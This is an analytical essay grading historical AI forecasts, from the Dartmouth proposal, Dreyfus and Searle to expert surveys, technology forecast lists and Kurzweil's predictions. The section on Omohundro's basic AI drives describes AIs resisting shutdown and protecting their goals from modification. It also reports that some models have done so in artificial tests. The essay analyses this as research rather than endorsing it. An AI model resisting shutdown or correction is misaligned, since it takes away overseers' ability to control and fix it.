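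- They assumed that an AI could do without most of the brain's processing. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. McCarthy and colleagues accepted that computers might be too small and slow for some tasks, but thought that the main obstacle was writing good enough programs.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that few predictions so plausible have turned out so wrong, and that the Dartmouth proposal's main fault was a lack of humility about which parts would be hard. This is a little unfair to its wording. The four proposers promised a significant advance on "one or more" problems and never defined "significant", so the literal claim has no resolution criteria. Armstrong and colleagues read into it a belief that these tasks would be fairly easy, and that belief was wrong.

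### Dreyfus's attack

Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organization, hired him through his brother Stuart to evaluate its AI program, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists who had an early success with quicksilver and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where quick results on easy cases were followed by grand claims and then stagnation.

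His explanation was that people have three abilities that programs lacked. They can take account of things at the edge of their attention, as when a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece. They can tell the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones. And they can tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as exact as the situation requires.

He illustrated the third ability with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher in machine translation. In a story about a child looking for a toy box, readers know at once that the "pen" in "the box was in the pen" is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work this out, since nobody could supply a computer with all the facts that people use in such cases.

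Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well at rote tasks and simple formal systems, make limited progress on complex formal ones such as chess, and fail at everyday activities such as understanding language. He thought that people should use computers as partners in the short run, and that machines able to handle such everyday activities would have to be non-digital.

Armstrong and colleagues classify Dreyfus's critique as issues and metastatements, based on the outside view, philosophical argument and non-expert judgement. They find it remarkably perceptive about what would be difficult and why, but say that Dreyfus overstated his conclusions. They also fault him for not foreseeing that researchers would invent new methods. His case for a permanent limit assumed that later programs would work much like those of 1965.

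### What a fair judge could have noticed in 1965

The central result of the 2014 paper is that Dreyfus was for decades a better guide than the Dartmouth group, which had looked more trustworthy. This is less baffling given that a judge in 1955 had little except credentials to go on. Even those were weaker than they looked, because the four experts knew from experience what computers could do but had never built an AI, so they had no feedback on the task they were forecasting. A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, the version of the Dartmouth study that Armstrong posted online, suggested treating the proposal as a project estimate and comparing it with other ambitious research projects. Project estimates often start from the available time and money instead of the work, which would have been a reason for doubt even in 1955.

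By 1965 the judge had ten years of results as well. Dreyfus had collected several forecasts by people in the field that a reader could already check:

| Forecast | Due | Position in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| A device that reads a whole page at a glance (Reifler, 1957) | 1959 | Nobody had built one |
| A reliable, versatile print reader (estimates that Bar-Hillel reported in 1959) | About 1964 | Nobody had built one |
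| Machines that prove interesting theorems in number theory (Gelernter, 1960) | 1963 | They had not done so |
| A computer as world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960 |

All three forecasts whose dates had passed were wrong. Checking could also show that an apparent success was less impressive than it seemed. One prominent scientist praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it around the year 300.

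The judge should have allowed for the fact that Dreyfus chose the examples. There were also successes, some of which he reported. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, and Hao Wang's logic program had proved 52 theorems in under five minutes. Dreyfus's account of the record was also open to dispute. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher, later drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with sections on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties and on the geometry proof.

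But much of the damaging evidence came from insiders. Bar-Hillel had become pessimistic about machine translation, and so had Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary. By then, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation. Newell had written that most of the organizational problems in his own programs remained unsolved. Dreyfus's lack of expertise mattered much less where he repeated what experts had said.

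Dreyfus's evidence supported the claim that the work was much harder than researchers expected, which is a much weaker claim than his conclusion that digital computers can't do it. He wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would get, but then argued that a boundary must exist somewhere. Forecasters in 1965 would probably have done best to accept his diagnosis, expect the deadlines to slip badly, and leave open whether there was a permanent limit.

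Dreyfus's 1965 paper said which kinds of task would go well and which would go badly, and its reasons for the near-term failures were mostly good. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, one reader called him a "stopped clock" who answered "never" to everything, and argued that such a person is only a baseline for others to beat. That seems too harsh given how specific the paper was, but the reader was right that one striking success is weak evidence of a good method.

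### Three predictions from the Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he couldn't read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands out symbols that people outside take for a native speaker's answers to questions about a story. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

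One reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man inside it doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rules and worked outdoors, he would contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Armstrong and colleagues classify the paper as an issue or metastatement combined with a scenario, supported by philosophical argument and expert judgement. They find four assumptions in it: that the room preserves everything relevant about a program, that intuitions about the room are therefore a good guide to programs, that the room merely shuffles symbols, and that people do something more. Other philosophers reject some of these, so Searle's expertise can't settle the matter. Like Lucas's argument, Searle's puts no limit on what an AI can do, so the three predictions come from the intuitions around it:

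1. Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
2. Symbolic AI, the approach that dominated at the time, will not succeed. Its supporters wrote programs that manipulated labels such as "red" and "block", and wrongly credited them with understanding the words.
3. Other things being equal, a team that builds an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than a team that copies the mind's functions with ordinary programming.

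The third needs a further premise, that it is harder to imitate understanding without having any.

The 2014 verdict was that the first two predictions had come true, because the field had moved away from symbolic AI, and that it was too early to judge the third. The evidence is good for the second prediction but poor for the first, since researchers can abandon a method without any help from philosophy. Giving Searle the credit is also a problem. A reader of *AI prediction case study 3* objected that his argument applies to every AI a computer can run, not just to symbolic ones. The paper supports this reading, since Searle extends the argument to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". The failure of one kind of program is therefore little evidence for or against his argument.

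### Omohundro's thesis, weak and strong

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. His example in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess robot that resists being turned off unless its designers are very careful. The robot would resist without being programmed to, because it can't win at chess if it is off.

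This too is a metastatement, based on philosophical argument and expert judgement, with an implicit outside view that puts all goal-maximizing agents in one class. Armstrong and colleagues divide it into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design *could* develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely *would*. Omohundro leaned towards the strong claim when he wrote that "almost all systems" would protect their goals.

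They regard the weak form as nearly certain, because each step in Omohundro's argument makes the AI better at achieving its original goal. The strong form also relies on the idea that an AI will turn itself into a consistent maximizer of a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. The argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again, which leaves it with what it started with and three pennies poorer.

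But this doesn't show that the AI would choose to change. It might lose only small amounts in practice, as most people do. It might fear that a rigid utility function would leave out something it values, or it might belong to a group whose members agree not to exploit one another. Full consistency would also take more computation than any real machine has. So one hidden assumption is that the benefits of becoming a maximizer outweigh the risks.

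Another objection is that many people turn down power and make no effort to become more rational. Their behavior is relevant evidence if AIs could have any motive that a human can have. The strong form has to assume either that AIs would differ from these people or that such people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. It also assumes that realistic AIs are similar enough for general claims about them to hold, and that their drives would be strong enough to override everything else.

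Armstrong and colleagues found these assumptions plausible but unproven, and recommended the thesis as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. They also took critics' repeated proposals of easy but flawed solutions as evidence for a closely related thesis, that AIs would be dangerous unless very well designed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the people who found the flaws were defending the thesis. Since 2014, researchers have seen some AI models resist shutdown or changes to their goals in artificial tests, which supports the weak form but doesn't establish the strong one.

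### The grades in 2026

| Claim | Grade in 2014 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth: the tasks would be fairly easy | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dartmouth: machines can do them in principle | Open | Right for language and much problem solving |
| Dreyfus: the optimism of 1965 would fade | Right | Right |
| Dreyfus: digital computers can't handle ambiguous language | Right about the difficulty, too extreme about the limit | Wrong about the limit |
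| Searle 1: philosophical progress may help | Right | Unsupported |
| Searle 2: symbolic AI would not succeed | Right | Right |
| Searle 3: brain-like components have the advantage | Too early to judge | Depends on what "brain-like" means |
| Omohundro, weak form | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Omohundro, strong form | Needs unproven assumptions | Still open |

The biggest changes concern language. Dreyfus wrote that "the digital computer by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance". By 2022, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes, language models on digital computers could write college-level essays and pass graduate entrance exams. Current models easily interpret the pen sentence and new sentences of the same kind. They learned to do this by training on enormous amounts of text, without anyone listing the facts. Bar-Hillel had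 allowed for this, since he doubted that any machine would translate consistently well unless it could learn. Dreyfus's argument went wrong where he dismissed learning, on the grounds that learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack.

Dreyfus was closer to the truth about the style of processing. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that tasks like translation might need a machine whose individual components don't perform simple, easily described functions. This fits a modern neural network fairly well, except that the network is software on digital chips. Dreyfus knew that a digital computer could simulate a brain in principle, but thought solving the equations for its chemistry would take far too long. Neural networks avoid this problem by leaving out the chemistry and simulating much simpler units.

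The third prediction from Searle's paper depends on the same fact. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools of early AI research, one that manipulated symbols and one that simulated the interactions of neurons. If a simulated network of neurons counts as brain-like, the prediction has come true. But Searle thought that an AI with real understanding would need the brain's causal powers, which no program could supply. On that reading, special hardware or living tissue should have had the advantage, but ordinary digital computers are far ahead. Even this isn't a clean test, because far more money and effort have gone into digital machines.

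The Dartmouth proposal looks better than it did in 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed any of its tasks. Its seven topics included neural networks. Self-improvement is partly under way, since AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, though people still direct the research. But the proposal was wrong about computing power. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters, which is small by current standards, needs over 200,000 times the memory of the IBM 701. Researchers also made progress by describing a way to learn, rather than by describing intelligence precisely as the conjecture suggested, and they still only partly understand what the trained networks do.

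Whether a grade can change depends on the form of the claim. Simon's chess forecast failed permanently in 1967, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. A claim that something is impossible can look right, and the opposite claim wrong, for decades before both grades reverse in a single year. When the forecasts were graded in 2014, the evidence showed that language was hard for computers, but not yet that they could handle it.

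As one remedy, a reader of *AI prediction case study 2* proposed splitting a forecast of "never" into a series of periods and scoring each one. Suppose someone asks every ten years from 1965 whether computers will interpret ambiguous everyday sentences about as well as people do within ten years. The answer was "no" for the five decades to 2015 and "yes" for the decade to 2025. A forecaster who always said 0% would have had a perfect average Brier score of 0 in 2015, slightly better than the 0.01 of a rival who always said 10%. By 2025 the rival would have been ahead, with an average of 0.143 against 0.167.

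## Published dates for human-level AI and surveys of researchers

Unlike Searle and Dreyfus, many people have named a year for human-level AI, enough that their predictions can be compared. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

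### Turning each prediction into one year

The 95 predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong went through the list and reduced each to a single median year:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without correcting it.

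Armstrong defended the last rule by arguing that the list contained about as many predictions of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI. Other cases required judgement. A coder could read "within thirty years" as a range with its midpoint 15 years away or as a deadline 30 years away, so the choice could move a prediction by 15 years.

The predictors also meant different things by human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives the example of two researchers questioned by the same interviewer. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever its abilities. Nils Nilsson instead asked when AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. A database that records only the year each researcher gave omits this difference.

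Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Only one year can be right, so most of the predictions must be wrong by decades. The middle of the distribution could still be informative if the individual errors partly cancel out.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for bad AI predictions. One is that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death. About nine would have done so by chance if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over 60 years, so there is little sign of the law.

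The other explanation is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too late to prove the researcher wrong in mid-career. The data fit this explanation better than the first. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer predictors were making the same mistakes.

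But forecasters could keep predicting AI in about 20 years without making a mistake. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year until it arrives, the median wait is always 20 years, so a well-informed forecaster would say 1980 if asked in 1960, and 2030 if asked in 2010. Fifty years without AI would have only an 18% chance under this model, which is evidence against the model but doesn't rule it out. AI Impacts found weak evidence that people favor dates about 20 years away and little evidence that a bias is the cause.

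### The misread column

The 2012 paper claimed that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 34% were for AI arriving in 16 to 25 years, compared with 39% of the 33 labelled as non-expert. If the labels had been right, this similarity would have suggested that expertise adds little to a forecast of AI.

The labels were wrong. Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from other people. It did have columns recording how each predictor had arrived at a date, and one of these, headed "expert authority", seems to have marked predictions that relied only on expert intuition, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. Exactly 62 predictions carried the mark. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

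An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on general AI, were in the non-expert group, and the journalist Brad Darrach was in the expert group. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Grace found about ten entries that were obviously misplaced and considered another 30 doubtful for other reasons. These entries made the comparison almost useless as evidence about expertise.

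Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' occupation. In this table, AGI researchers are those who aim to build general AI, as distinct from the rest of the AI field.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ, but they are tiny. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% in the fourth row a single prediction. The differences also don't show that AGI researchers know more, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to become AGI researchers.

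Several of the original findings still hold after the correction. The wide disagreement and the failed test of the Maes-Garreau law did not depend on the misread column. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remains in every group except "others", though the evidence is thin. The theoretical case for distrusting these experts also stands, because they never get feedback on such predictions. But the data do not support the claim that experts predict AI in the same way as everyone else.

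### Early surveys

A collection of quotations includes only people who chose to speak. A survey can avoid this problem by asking everyone in a defined group, but early surveys rarely did. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* lists several that questioned people at conferences on advanced AI, where enthusiasts were overrepresented. In 2011, 35 participants at one such conference gave a median year of 2050, but that figure left out five who doubted that human-level AI would ever come. At another conference, in 2006, 41% said that computers would never simulate "every aspect of human intelligence". But many respondents were students, and some may have taken the phrase to include consciousness.

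The forecasts from two early surveys can now be checked. In one, from 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked experts when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was "more than 50 years", which was correct but set no upper limit on how long it would take.

In the second, more demanding survey, David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship in 1989 when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 who answered, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late and one said "never". Eleven of the late guesses were for 2010 or beyond. Most participants were too pessimistic, even though they built chess programs and could see how those programs did in every tournament. Extending the trend in chess performance gave almost exactly the right year.

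### The 2023 survey and its 39 tasks

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest survey of AI researchers up to 2023. In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the team paid respondents $50 and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. Only 7.6% of those who answered had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would come.

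Some bias remained. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected AI to surpass people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. The survey's dates are therefore probably a little later than the whole field would give.

Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs for each milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A headline such as "50% by 2047" gives the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which few respondents may have had in mind.

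The survey also asked about 39 tasks, with about 250 people answering for each. They included physical tasks, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, as well as writing a bestselling novel and building a website that takes payments. This is a partial decomposition of human-level AI, since a machine that could do all 39 might not be able to do everything else. But it is much easier to check whether a machine can do one of these tasks than whether it is "human-level".

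The respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the median forecast dates moved earlier by an average of one year. Over the same period, the forecasts for AI matching people at everything moved earlier by 13 years under one wording and 48 under another. Changes this large are hard to explain by what the respondents had learned about particular tasks, even though distant dates have more room to move.

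### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level performance in two ways. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as existing when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In both questions, they excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

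| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In all three surveys, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks, which is the wrong order. If jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job, so the occupations milestone can't come after the tasks milestone, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high.

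The conflict is plainer in the raw answers, which involve no curve fitting. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, the median probability people gave for AI being able to perform every task within 20 years was 30%, while the median for every occupation was 2%. No individual contradicted themselves, because different participants got the two questions, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs.

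Such an inconsistency has a cost that doesn't depend on what happens. Imagine one forecaster who gives 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations, and a rival who gives 16% for both. Their total Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

| What happens within 20 years | 30% and 2% | 16% and 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| Every occupation, but not every task | 1.050 | 0.731 |
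| Both milestones | 1.450 | 1.411 |

The rival forecast does better in every row, and the only other combination, every task but not every occupation, is impossible. We can therefore know without waiting 20 years that 30% and 2% can't both be good forecasts, though this doesn't show that 16% is a good one.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differed so much, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. First, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Second, before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, which is roughly what they do themselves. Thinking about the hardest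 cases may have pushed their dates later. If so, the forecast for tasks could be too early because people overlooked the hard cases, or the forecast for occupations could be too late because people dwelt on them.

In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending each answer at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks than to the 93 from the one about occupations. This is only modest support for the shorter forecast, since the estimates of distance are also guesses and one area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than all of them doing so.

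Asking researchers for probabilities at fixed years, instead of years at fixed probabilities, also had a large effect. It moved the 50% point for every task from 17 years away to 34. The same change had already produced later forecasts in 2016. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that effects like these are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. Researchers may not even have a settled opinion on the date for a survey to measure.

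Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for full automation of labor. The survey told respondents to ignore adoption when forecasting full automation of labor, so deployment time should not account for the later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless states that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability.

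Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to the two questions and reporting a range. His combined estimate is a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%. The range is a fairer summary than "2047", but pooling conflicting answers doesn't resolve the inconsistency between them.

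### What has happened since

No newer wave of the survey has replaced the 2023 results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 survey, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon". More recently, the monthly expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has forecast the arrival of AGI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, a policy view that people can hold with very different dates in mind.

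The 39 tasks offer a better check, and the early evidence suggests that the researchers' forecasts were too late. In 2022 their median year for AI to write simple Python code, such as a sorting program, was around 2027. In 2023 it was around 2025, although AI could arguably do this already and certainly could by 2024. Part of their error was therefore about what AI could already do, which is much easier to correct than an error about the future.

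The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build the payment website and fine-tune a language model (train an existing one further) from a one-sentence instruction. AI agents can already do both. Their largest error may be in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem, yet AI has already helped to solve several such problems. The survey required a solution "without more input from humans", so whether a proof counts depends on how much the mathematicians contributed.

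These cases may not be representative, because the survey's resolution criteria make it harder to identify forecasts that were too early than forecasts that were too late. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, make AI do it in less than a year. A successful demonstration proves that a task is feasible, so forecasts that were too late can be identified quickly. But if no robot has beaten the fastest human runners over five kilometers by the median date, perhaps no lab could have built one, or perhaps none tried. Whether such a forecast was too early can remain in dispute for years.

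However, other evidence points in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the general public, but still underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had a stake in this result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too low. Faster-than-expected progress on near-term tasks is a reason to make the later dates earlier, but it's unclear by how much, because the researchers never said how their forecasts for the tasks were connected to their forecasts for everything else.

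## Lists of technology forecasts graded after the fact, from 1967 to Kurzweil

Most published dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so it is too early to grade them. But forecasters have also published long lists of smaller technology predictions, and many of those have come due. Published hit rates, the share of predictions on a list that came true, range from below 10% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people counted and in how hard the predictions were.

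### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list.

The panel's eight experts, from industry and universities, independently scored the predictions from 1 to 5. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had, and a 3 meant one that hadn't come true yet but might. Wrong predictions got a 4, or a 5 if the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about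 45% met that standard. The best scores went to predictions such as the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

This scale mixes up whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. If five judges give a 2 and three give a 3, the average is 2.375 and the prediction fails, although most of the panel thought it had come true. If four judges give a 1 and four give a 3, the average is 2 and the prediction passes.

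Albright also sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were accurate, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend. This is plausible, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results, and it explains only one field on one list.

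Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation arriving by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks a second list in the book counts against reading "great likelihood" as mildly as 65–90%. That list has 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or chances of about 17% to 83%. The 100 main predictions should therefore all have been above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of those 85%, their average Brier score would have been 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

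### Larger samples

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, finished a much bigger exercise for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and 2,092 of them were specific enough to assess. They could check 1,055 of these against later evidence, compared with 310 in an earlier round.

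Mullins also worked on the related journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts of computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the data couldn't explain why. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the results give no reason to shift all technology forecasts earlier or later.

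Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The long-range forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them a wider margin of error.

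Mullins found that six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) doesn't find that comparison convincing. It is hard to set up because the result depends on the range of dates from which the random guess is drawn. A ten-year forecast has a six-year window, so a random date from the next 20 years would land in it 30% of the time, and one from the next 60 years 10% of the time. A 38% success rate looks slightly better than chance on the first assumption and far better on the second.

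The finding about methods also needs care because the methods were not randomly assigned to subjects. People extend trends for subjects with good data, and any method might forecast those subjects well.

### Why military forecasts scored 76%

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found long-range forecasts to be much more accurate. It collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, making 637 assessments in total. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

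Different grading rules probably explain most of the gap between this score and the 14% found by Fye and colleagues. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, whether as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use. A weapon that arrived 15 years early still counted, whereas Fye and colleagues would have marked the forecast wrong. So the military forecasters were mostly right about whether a technology would arrive, which fits the finding that experts are best at predicting this, but their score is little evidence of whether they could have named the year.

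Kott and Perconti also show how much the score for the same list can rise when the grading standard changes. The score is 81% when they count every forecast that was at least half right, and 89% when they count every forecast that pointed to an active and productive line of research.

The gap between fields appears here too, with forecasts about sensing, communication and command scoring 0.87 on average and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scoring 0.65. The lowest score, 0.50, was for weapons fired at visible targets, but some of those forecasts contradicted one another. For example, one source predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have laser weapons, while two others predicted aircraft with lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. Forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way. With two such contradictory pairs among its nine forecasts, this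 category couldn't have scored much above 0.78.

The 0.76 has two further problems. Many of the original forecasts came with caveats, such as "if research goes well", which Kott and Perconti replaced with plain statements that the technology would exist. They also didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. They consider the second problem more serious, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that never arrived. Similarly, a list of correct AI predictions about chess and speech recognition would get full marks even if its author had not foreseen language models.

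### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* included predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split the ones for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order, with instructions to work down the list. A prediction could come true as late as 2011. The volunteers also had to judge whether it would have been useful to somebody planning in 1999, not whether it looked impressive in hindsight. They made 531 assessments:

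| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues add the first two rows to get a success rate of 42%. The rate is 27% if only "true" counts, or 48% excluding assessments that reached no verdict. In a separate exercise by volunteers on a website called Youtopia, 57% of verdicts were false or weakly false, compared with 46% here, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomized.

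Kurzweil's own figures were far higher. Reviews he commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%) or 127 out of 147 (86%). *Futurist predictions*, by the engineer Dan Luu, quotes a supporter who said the 127 included 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The totals of 108, 147 and 172 also show that people disagree on where one prediction ends and the next begins. If a sentence predicts three things and two happen, a grader can record either one miss, or two hits and a miss.

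Armstrong and colleagues think 42% is impressive for predictions as specific as many of Kurzweil's, such as that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They take the result as support for his main model, in which exponential trends in computing continue. But they trust his judgement less, because someone who grades himself so generously is probably not learning from his errors. They also reject his wider "Law of Accelerating Returns", which puts computing, technology and biological evolution on one accelerating path. They test the law by imagining a different history, and it fails because a few meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years without affecting how fast chips improve.

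Armstrong later organized a similar grading of 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of the verdicts, 12% were "true", down from 27% in the earlier grading. One would expect a drop when the forecast horizon doubles, though the predictions and the graders also differed.

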